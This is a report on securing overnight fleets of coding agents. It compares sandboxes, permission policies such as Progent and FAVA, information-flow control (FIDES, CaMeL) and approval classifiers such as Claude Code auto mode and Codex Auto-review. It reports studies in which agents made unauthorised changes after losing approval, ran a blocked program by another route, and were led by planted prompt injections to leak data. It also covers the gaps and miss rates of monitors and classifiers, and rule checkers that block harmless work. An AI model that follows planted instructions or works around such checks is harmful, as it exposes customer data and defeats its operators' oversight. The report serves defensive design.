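Tool results still go to Anthropic because the model needs them to choose its next action. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* claims that files and repositories stay inside the customer's perimeter, but this is true only of where they are stored. If the billing agent opens a file of customer records, the text it reads goes to Anthropic as a tool result. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, this split between the agent loop and the tools is what distinguishes Claude Managed Agents from OpenAI's toolkit for building agents.

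Self-hosting moves most of the security work to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, Anthropic still protects the sessions and the queue and isolates customers from each other. The customer has to secure the sandbox's software, restrict its network traffic, isolate tools from each other, and decide how long to keep the data that passes through the worker. It also has to protect the key that lets a worker claim sessions from the queue. Anthropic can detect unusual use of that key but can't know that someone has stolen it, and it doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox for tampering.

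Network restrictions matter more with self-hosting, because a sandbox inside the company may be able to reach systems that an outside one could not. If the retailer's firewall lets the sandbox reach both the test database and the live one, self-hosting makes the 2:14 command more dangerous. The retailer can hire a provider to run the machines. For example, Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes a choice between small virtual machines, which can run any Linux program, and a lighter sandbox. The retailer would still have to decide what each sandbox may contact.

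### What tight limits cost

*Permission Denied* found that stricter company policies made 12 coding agents less successful, and it also shows where that loss comes from. The operating system enforced the policies, and the study measured how much work the agents still finished and at what cost, not whether they chose to obey.

The 12 agents attempted each of 89 command-line tasks three times under each of three policies. The loosest gave them administrator rights, an open network and write access everywhere. The middle one removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to 205 common developer domains plus the model provider's own, made most of the file system read-only and closed the remaining ways to gain higher privileges. The agents were not warned of these limits and saw ordinary error messages when they hit them.

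Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% when the strictest policy also limited network and file access. Losing administrator rights therefore accounted for about three quarters of the drop. This is encouraging for allowlists, although a list of 205 domains is generous and leaves many places where an agent could send data.

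The loss was also fairly predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. The agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks where it did, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution. The retailer could do a similar check before 9 p.m. by running the ordinary build and tests of a few services inside the sandbox. If these fail, the agents will probably struggle too, and the engineer can fix the policy instead of losing a night of work.

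Agents that met a limit seldom gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Under the strictest policy, runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 refusals. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks, where the median cost roughly tripled. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from its source code. These workarounds were legitimate, but an agent this persistent may also find a gap in the restrictions that the operator did not know about.

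The limits affected models differently. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. A company that picks a model using a benchmark run without such limits may therefore pick the wrong one for its own sandbox.

### What the limits prevent

*Permission Denied* did not measure security, but *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both protection and task completion by switching security mechanisms on and off. Each of its 23 coding tasks combines a legitimate request with planted material meant to get the agent to do something extra, such as altering protected records. Programs checked separately whether the agent had done the requested work and whether the attacker's intended effects had occurred. The study ran the same model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses,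 including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, for a total of 2,500 runs.

The table gives the share of checks that found the attacker's effect or the requested work.

| Mechanism | Attack effects, off | Attack effects, on | Requested work, off | Requested work, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
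| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of banned commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Permissions for tool servers | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project's own settings as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions (one harness) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Comparing rows does not show which mechanism is best, because each was tested on its own two to four tasks and against its own attacks. Comparisons within a row are more reliable. Network isolation stopped nearly every attack effect. It also caused 162 work checks to fail, 161 of them for steps that needed the network. The agents' local coding was as good as before. In one task, the block stopped both a package download that the user wanted and a hidden transmission that the installation would have triggered. Allowing connections only to the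 package registry might have permitted the download and still stopped the transmission.

The averages combine harnesses with very different results. Limits on file locations removed every attack effect in Codex CLI, but the rate of attack effects stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. Command lists also had gaps. In one run, a harness refused to start a planted program, but the agent then ran it by another route that the list permitted. Zhu and colleagues removed the approval step, which raised the rate of attack effects from 29.2% to 95.6% and the share of work finished from 77.1% to 95.4%.

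An operator can't assume that a protection is on by default, either. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten mechanisms across 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 cases in which a harness had one. In 109 of those cases, the user had to switch the mechanism on.

### When the boundary fails

A sandbox protects outsiders only while its network boundary holds. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported failures of network isolation during cybersecurity evaluations.

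In such an evaluation, developers typically ask a model to attack practice targets, so the model's own caution does little to protect anyone outside the exercise. The network boundary therefore has to contain the attack.

Any single control may fail, which is a reason to have several. In the design that Pluto Security tested, a firewall and a proxy would still restrict network traffic if the control on address lookups failed.

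The retailer can test the sandbox boundary before the fleet starts. In *Permission Denied*, probes tried forbidden operations inside every sandbox before each run, and the run did not begin unless the sandbox blocked them. The engineer could run similar probes at 9 p.m. that try to connect to the live database and a few outside hosts. The probes would catch a wrong setting, but not a gap that nobody thought to test.

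### What a sandbox cannot protect

A tight sandbox suits a fleet because it doesn't have to judge individual actions. If the agents can't reach the live database, none of their 60,000 calls can harm it, and nobody has to read them to make sure. A model that checks each call will make some mistakes over a night, but a working network rule blocks the same host every time, even if an attacker has fully redirected the agent.

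A network allowlist blocks requests regardless of their purpose. It stops a download that a migration needs as well as one that would leak the code, and an agent blocked during the night may spend the rest of it trying workarounds. The engineer can prevent this by allowing more hosts, but each one is another place where the agent can change data or send it.

Some hosts must be on the allowlist because the agent's job is to change them. The billing agent must submit code and alter a database, and the sandbox cannot distinguish a correct change to those systems from a disastrous one. Goel's *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* traces many of the risks of cloud agents to tools with too much power rather than to new kinds of vulnerability, and isolation does not reduce that power over the systems an agent needs for its work. Blocking the sandbox's access to Railway would have prevented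 the PocketOS deletion. But if the agent's task had been to manage servers at Railway, it would have needed that access, and only a narrower token or a check on the deletion itself could have saved the data.

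## Written rules that check each tool call

A written permission policy can let an agent restart a server at Railway but stop it from deleting a storage volume, because the policy applies to the tool call itself. The same call under the same rules always gets the same decision.

### Allow, ask or disable

The simplest policy has one setting per tool. The operator can disable the tool, let its calls run automatically, or make each call wait for approval. Claude Managed Agents calls the last two settings `always_allow` and `always_ask` (Claude Platform Docs, *Permission policies*). It also has an `auto` setting, under which Anthropic's server evaluates each call in context instead of following a written rule.

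By default, built-in tools, including the shell, run automatically, while tools from outside servers wait for approval. A tool that the server's owner adds later therefore cannot run until someone approves it. An engineer who keeps these defaults gets 50 agents that can run any shell command without approval but stop at their first call to the ticketing system. A stopped session waits indefinitely. These settings do not cover custom tools that run inside the customer's own application, which has to do its own checking.

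Suppose the retailer's engineer writes this policy for the fleet:

| Tool | Source | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| File editor | Built in | Runs automatically |
| Shell and web access | Built in | Disabled |
| Test runner | Retailer's tool server | Runs automatically |
| Table tool, which changes database tables | Retailer's tool server | Waits for approval |

Four calls during the night would go like this:

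1. At 9:20 p.m. the billing agent edits a source file. The call runs.
2. At 11:40 it tries to look up an error message on the web. It gets an error because the tool is disabled, and has to work without the page.
3. At 2:14 a.m. it asks to add a column to its test database. The session pauses, and the agent does nothing for almost five hours.
4. At 2:31 the agent on the shipping service asks for a similar change, but it has mistaken the live database for its test copy. Its session pauses too.

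The policy stops both the harmless change and the dangerous one because it depends only on the tool's name. If the engineer had let the table tool run automatically, both changes would have gone through.

Many teams write finer rules in plain language, in an instruction file that the agent reads when it starts. The model may follow them, but often nothing enforces them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness.

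### Rules about arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules cover a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. In simplified notation, the billing agent's rules might be:

```
allow  edit_file     when path is inside "billing/"
allow  run_tests
allow  change_table  when database = "billing-test"
                     and action = "add column"
forbid change_table  when database = "shop-live"
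```

The checker applies the forbid rules for a tool first and the allow rules second. It blocks any call that matches no rule and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else. The checker is ordinary code with no model, so planted text cannot get it to make an exception.

Under these rules, the billing agent adds its column at 2:14 without waiting. With equivalent rules for the shipping service, the 2:31 call fails immediately. The forbid line is redundant at first, since no allow rule covers the live database, but it protects that database if someone later adds an allow rule that is too broad.

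Writing such rules by hand for every task would take a long time, so Progent has a model draft them:

1. The model reads the user's task and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. It has not yet seen any outside content.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result.
3. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
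4. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, compares the two policies.

The solver checks whether the new draft policy, P′, would allow any call that the old policy, P, would block. Formally, it tests whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. If the draft allows no new calls, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it widens the agent's access and needs approval.

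A planted instruction may therefore mislead the drafting model, but it cannot add a permission unless the approver agrees. Because removals take effect automatically, it might still cause the model to remove permissions the agent needs to finish its work.

The main test of Progent used *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking chores with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was in use. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

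These results provide little evidence about the solver, though. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every widening of access in these runs to imitate a careless user, so the solver's finding never blocked anything. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Its first draft, with no later updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates widened access, so that review might be manageable, at least for short tasks.

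The tests also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. A rule about tool calls cannot catch this kind of attack, because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that relying on a prompted model to update them creates a new weakness. It recommends using a separate model to evaluate updates. The solver partly addresses this objection because it still classifies a manipulated update that adds access as a widening, but it cannot determine whether the widening is legitimate. For example, if the first draft omitted the table tool, both the billing agent's genuine request at 2:14 and an attacker's request would count as widenings.

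### Rules about order

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the session. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) examined the instruction files of active open-source projects and found rules about order in 90% of them, such as a ban on committing code before running the tests. More than 40% also had nested conditions. A Progent rule checks the arguments of a single call, so the model has to update the policy at the right moment to express "submit only after the tests pass".

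FAVA includes the order in what it checks:

1. A model turns the task, the project's rules and the record of events into a structured list. The list covers the purpose of the task, the data and actions involved, any required steps and the places where data may end up, with the evidence for each entry.
2. Ordinary code turns the list into a graph. The nodes are data sources, tool calls and destinations, and the edges show where data flow and which steps must come first.
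3. Before any action with an outside effect, a solver checks the graph against the policy.
4. A gateway runs or blocks the action. Later events add to the graph, so restrictions from earlier in the session stay in force.

For example, the rule that secret data must not leave over the network becomes ∀v ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, send]), which means that no step v may both hold data labelled secret and have permission to send. The rule about tests becomes a condition that allows a commit only if an earlier node records that the tests passed.

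On 801 cases from four test sets, FAVA made the right decision 90.5% of the time. It blocked 631 of the 638 actions it should have blocked, but allowed only 94 of the 163 harmless ones, or 57.7%. Nearly all of those 94 came from two test sets on which it made no errors. In the larger of these, the benchmark itself supplied evidence about what had happened.

FAVA did much worse on harmless cases in the other two sets, where it often had to work from ordinary-language instructions. It allowed only 1 of 16 harmless cases on OctoBench, which tests whether coding agents follow a project's instructions, and 2 of 56 on OpenAgentSafety. A program that blocked everything would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and would have tied with FAVA on OpenAgentSafety. This version of FAVA might keep a fleet very safe but block so much harmless work that the fleet would finish few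 migrations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the model that reads the task. For example, FAVA blocked an apology for quoting an offensive message that the user had supplied, and in another case the model missed a project's rule about tests. The blocking is also partly deliberate, because the gateway refuses anything that remains ambiguous. The solver takes a median of 0.845 milliseconds per check, so 60,000 checks would take about a minute. Better extraction of rules from text could make the approach practical, but FAVA treats a shell command as a single coarse action, which is a serious limit for coding agents.

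### When every call is permitted but the flow is not

Suppose the agent on the refunds service has three permissions. It may read public bug reports about a payment library, because it needs to know about faults. It may read refund records, because it has to move them to a new format. It may also comment on the library's public page, so that it can report new bugs. A stranger has added a line to one bug report asking anyone with the same fault to attach some sample records. The agent makes three calls:

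1. It reads the bug report, as the rules allow.
2. It reads 20 refund records, as the rules also allow.
3. It posts a comment containing the records. The tool is on its list, the website is on the allowlist and the key is valid.

No single call breaks a rule, but customers' data are now public. A rule on a call's arguments could limit which page the agent comments on, but it would not show that the comment's text came from the refund records.

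Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the agent works. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual pairs of labels, which mark data as public or secret and as trusted or untrusted. When an agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label from each pair. The bug report is public and untrusted, while the refund records are secret and trusted, so anything the agent writes after reading both is secret and untrusted. A rule that only public data may go to a public page then blocks the third call, as does a rule that untrusted data may not influence a message to outsiders.

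Labels can also name permitted readers. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Labels spread, so once the model has read a single untrusted page, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the rules may block every important action for the rest of the night. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built to limit this. FIDES stores untrusted or secret results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents.

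If the main model needs a fact from the bug report, a second model with no tools reads the report and answers in a fixed format, such as a version number, that has no room for a planted instruction. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that even a one-word answer can do harm, depending on the question it settles. If the question is whether a draft has approval for release, a "yes" from an untrusted document could expose confidential data. The policy therefore also has to specify which sources may answer which questions.

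CaMeL separates the roles more strictly. One model sees the user's trusted request and writes the plan as a Python program, and a second model processes the untrusted data (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The second model has no tools, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). Text planted in the untrusted data therefore cannot add a step to the program. It might change a value, such as an email's recipient, but the interpreter can then block secret data from being sent there.

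*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email cannot make that distinction. It also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexibility makes programs hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

FIDES stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. With the policy checks switched off, practical attacks succeeded against it, so hiding data alone was not enough. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the AgentDojo attacks.

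When the harness summarises older material to save space during a ten-hour session, the summary has to keep the labels. Shah and Kathrotia note that later checks no longer work if the summary drops them. If the whole summary instead gets the lowest trust level of anything in it, one web page makes the entire history untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or keeping untrusted results in variables, as FIDES does.

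### Between the check and the change

The harness applies a rule before a call runs, but the call makes its change afterwards, often at another service. Under the simple policy, the billing agent's request from 2:14 waits until the engineer approves it at 7. Another agent may have altered the same table in the meantime, so the engineer may be relying on information that is nearly five hours old.

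*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults in three agent products, all since fixed. In five cases, an approval stayed valid after something important had changed. For example, a user approved a script, and the product then ran a rewritten version of it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments the user never saw. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the collection does not show how common such faults are.

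A policy's restrictions can also fail to reach the service. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the policy lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the agent's credential is only a general permission to send mail. Because the credential is valid, the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is for the service that makes the change to check the authority at that moment. It needs one complete justification with these parts:

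- The approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it still hold, such as the version of the table.
- Any earlier steps it depends on have finished.
- The change is exactly the one that the approval covers.
- The session or branch of work that requested it has not been cancelled.

All the parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A service that checks each part separately would find a live approval (number 3) and a current version (number 8) and make the change, although no live approval covers version 8.

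The service also has to check and write in one indivisible step, so that nothing can change in between. If a separate service keeps the approvals, it can issue a short-lived, single-use permit, which the database uses up when it writes. However, the permit may stay valid briefly after someone withdraws the original approval.

Santos-Grueiro tested how five models behaved when their authority changed partway through a task. The models had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. When nobody told them that their authority had changed and the service did not check it, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 25 of 36 tasks with an unauthorised change, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one task and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the models instead had a tool for looking up their current authority, GPT-5.6 Sol made two unauthorised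 changes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 22, because it seldom used the tool. Telling agents that an approval has been withdrawn helps, but an approval may also end after the agent last checked.

In a coding test, three of the models tried to publish software to the live system after losing approval to do so. A service that did not check approvals accepted all 12 attempts, and a service that checked them at the last moment accepted none. After being refused, the agents published to a test system in 11 of the 12 cases, under a separate approval that their instructions mentioned. An agent that is refused overnight can therefore keep working if it has a permitted alternative.

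The final check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, but it rejects more changes when many agents work on the same thing. When 16 workers changed one record at once, only one change in 16 succeeded, because it made the other 15 approvals out of date. If the retailer's 50 agents shared a test database and each approval named the version of the whole database, they would keep cancelling one another's approvals. The engineer should tie each approval to the one table it concerns.

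### Rules for open-ended work

The main objection to written rules, as to credentials, is that nobody can foresee what a migration will need. Rules written at 9 p.m. may leave out the table tool, or be so loose that they protect very little.

Costa and colleagues make the objection more precise by dividing tasks into two kinds. In a data-independent task, the same sequence of calls works whatever the data are. For example, an agent can forward a report to a manager without reading it. In a data-dependent task, the agent has to see results before choosing its next step. Most of a migration is like this, since the agent reads a failing test to find out what to fix. A plan that hides all the data from the model cannot handle such work, so the designer has to let the model see some of the data.

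The measured losses in task success are fairly small on short tasks. Shi and colleagues report that success on AgentDojo was about the same with Progent as with no defence. FIDES's data-hiding mechanism lowered success by 6.3% with the policy checks off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner. Better models may therefore reduce the losses from strict rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts the same for CaMeL and calls its current losses modest.

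Rules for these chores are much easier to write than rules for a night of programming. One AgentDojo task asks how many appointments the user has today, and the policy writer can learn almost everything they need from that request. FAVA's results on OctoBench are closer to the retailer's case, and the rules in that test blocked nearly all the harmless work. None of these evaluations ran agents for ten hours on a migration, so it is unknown how much harmless work such a fleet would lose. The loss is probably well above Progent's figures if the rules have to list everything the agent may do.

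A short list of forbidden effects is much easier to write in advance. Whatever the billing migration turns out to need, the agent must not access the live database or put customers' data in the code it submits. Progent supports fixed rules of this kind, which rules drafted by the model cannot override. The retailer could write a few for the whole fleet and change only the service's name in each copy. They would address the most damaging mistakes, though they would not stop every one.

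The rest of the policy takes more work. When Shi and colleagues wrote rules by hand for Agent Security Bench, they cut successful attacks to zero, but they had to know which tools to trust. FIDES needs someone to label the data sources. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, connecting each of three services to the final check took about 100 lines of code on top of a shared base. That check protects only against changes in facts that somebody listed. Rules also go out of date. If a tool starts forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments, the old rule will still allow the call.

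Zhou and Zhang propose letting agents explore before anyone sets their permissions, since finding out what a task needs may take less access than doing it. The retailer could start its agents at 8 p.m. with read-only access and invented data. By 9, the billing agent might have found the missing column and asked for the table tool, and the engineer could approve that request and similar ones from the other 49 agents before going home. For surprises that still come up after midnight, the engineer could let the policy widen automatically if the change affects only the agent's own test database, and block all other widening until morning.

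## Approval of actions by people and by classifiers

Written rules can't cover every action in advance. When a billing agent asks to change a database table, a person, or an approval classifier acting in their place, may still have to decide whether the user would want that particular change.

### How people answer permission prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

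Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue. A user who sees dozens of similar prompts a day, nearly all harmless, stops reading them closely. Refusing a prompt also delays the work, while approving it usually does no visible harm.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of user inattention. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of all prompts. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Plans are also an imperfect comparison, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

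Users' settings show more clearly that they want fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with the word "python". For many users, then, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check.

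A fleet makes the problem worse. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval to leave the sandbox. At that rate, the retailer's 60,000 calls would produce 4,320 requests overnight, or about seven a minute.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode sends these decisions to a classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026 and for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Scripted runs still start in manual mode, so an engineer who launches 50 agents from a script has to select auto mode explicitly.

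A call goes through these steps:

1. The operator's written rules apply first, but auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, since dangerous commands could otherwise skip the classifier.
2. File reads, searches and other calls on a built-in allowlist run at once.
3. So do edits to files inside the project folder.
4. Everything else goes to a fast filter. A model reads the transcript and gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
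5. If the filter says to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of its earlier processing.
6. If the second stage also refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the refusal.
7. After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code turns to a person or, in a scripted run, ends the session.

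The classifier has more than twenty default block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and running production deployments. It checks each tool call against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then considers what the user authorised. Anthropic instructs it to read consent narrowly, so it should not treat "clean up my branches" as authorising a mass deletion, or the question "can we fix this?" as permission to make the fix.

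By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in. The retailer can list the other repositories, storage and domains it trusts, so that routine internal work doesn't look like a leak. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

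The limit of three refusals could be a problem for the billing agent. If the classifier refuses the agent's command to add the column, and then refuses two other versions of it, a scripted run ends. The service then has no agent working on it until morning, even if adding the column was harmless.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the agent's own prose because it might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that a target definitely belongs to it when it has only guessed.

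The classifier's input also omits tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the billing service's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never receives the file, but if the agent tries to follow the instruction, the classifier can refuse the call because it would send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned.

However, the missing text may contain facts the classifier needs. When the billing agent asks to add a column, the evidence that its database is a test copy may be in a settings file the agent read earlier. The classifier can see that the agent opened the file but not what was in it.

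Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. Later versions of the classifier also receive selected facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

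This design gives the user's own words a lot of weight. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various agent defences leave open, tested auto mode by instructing an agent to make particular calls. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. The retailer's engineer should therefore word the 9 p.m. task carefully, especially since the same wording probably goes to all 50 agents. "Make whatever database changes the tests need" could pass as consent to alter live records, whereas "change only the billing test database" would be hard to misread.

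### Error rates when danger is rare

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the version it had then, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
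| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% matters most because it comes from real cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

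If 10 of the fleet's 60,000 calls are dangerous and every call goes through a classifier with the March error rates, the classifier misses about 1.7 of the dangerous calls on average and blocks about 240 of the 59,990 harmless ones. Only about one in 30 blocked calls is dangerous. If the misses are independent, the classifier has about a 16% chance of stopping all ten dangerous calls.

The 240 mistaken refusals average about five per agent, so most agents would stay below the limit of 20. The fast filter alone would let through only 0.7 dangerous calls, but it would block about 5,100 harmless ones, or 102 per agent, so nearly every session would hit the limit. The reasoning stage therefore makes long runs possible, but with it about one more dangerous call gets through each night.

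The true number of mistaken refusals may be lower, because many calls never reach the classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, have included a refusal since mid-May 2026. If mistaken refusals averaged five per session, nearly every session would include one, although Gusto's sessions may be much shorter than ten hours. Dangerous calls can also skip the classifier. If one of the ten dangerous calls is an edit inside the project folder, it runs unchecked.

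### A study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that a classifier can do better than people comes from a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

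| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode's classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A tired reviewer would therefore add little as a second check.

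The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because all of these commands were dangerous. But the testers blocked few of them even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

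The study's setting was artificial, since the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Someone about to change their own live database would probably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a classifier with a list of forbidden actions handles such commands better than the disputed cases in which it misjudges whether the user consented. Finally, the company that sells auto mode ran the study.

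The result is still hard to dismiss because the gap is so large. Even if careful users caught four times as many commands as the testers, they would catch only 54%. But the result doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful expert. In March, Anthropic itself wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

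Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among those flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode ones.

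These are shares of flagged sessions, and the system may flag sessions differently in each mode. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally harmful.

People also choose the mode to suit the work. One Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends that users review such changes themselves. Manual sessions may contain more harm because they involve more dangerous tasks. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

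### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it relies mainly on a sandbox, where it can edit files and run commands without approval. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request in place of the user. OpenAI stresses that this changes only who reviews the request and doesn't expand what the sandbox allows.

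In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At these rates, the retailer's fleet would stop about 18 times overnight instead of asking for approval 4,320 times. Those stops could still leave up to 18 agents idle until morning.

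On synthetic tests in April, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections meant to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer rated some of those actions as not serious enough to block. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different test cases.

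The reviewer does not check what happens inside the sandbox, so a command that wipes the project folder might run without review, whereas auto mode would send it to the classifier. Codex's design therefore works best when the sandbox contains nothing whose loss would seriously harm the company. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer should not count as protection against a model that hides its intentions, so other kinds of monitoring are needed for that risk.

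### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had worked, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

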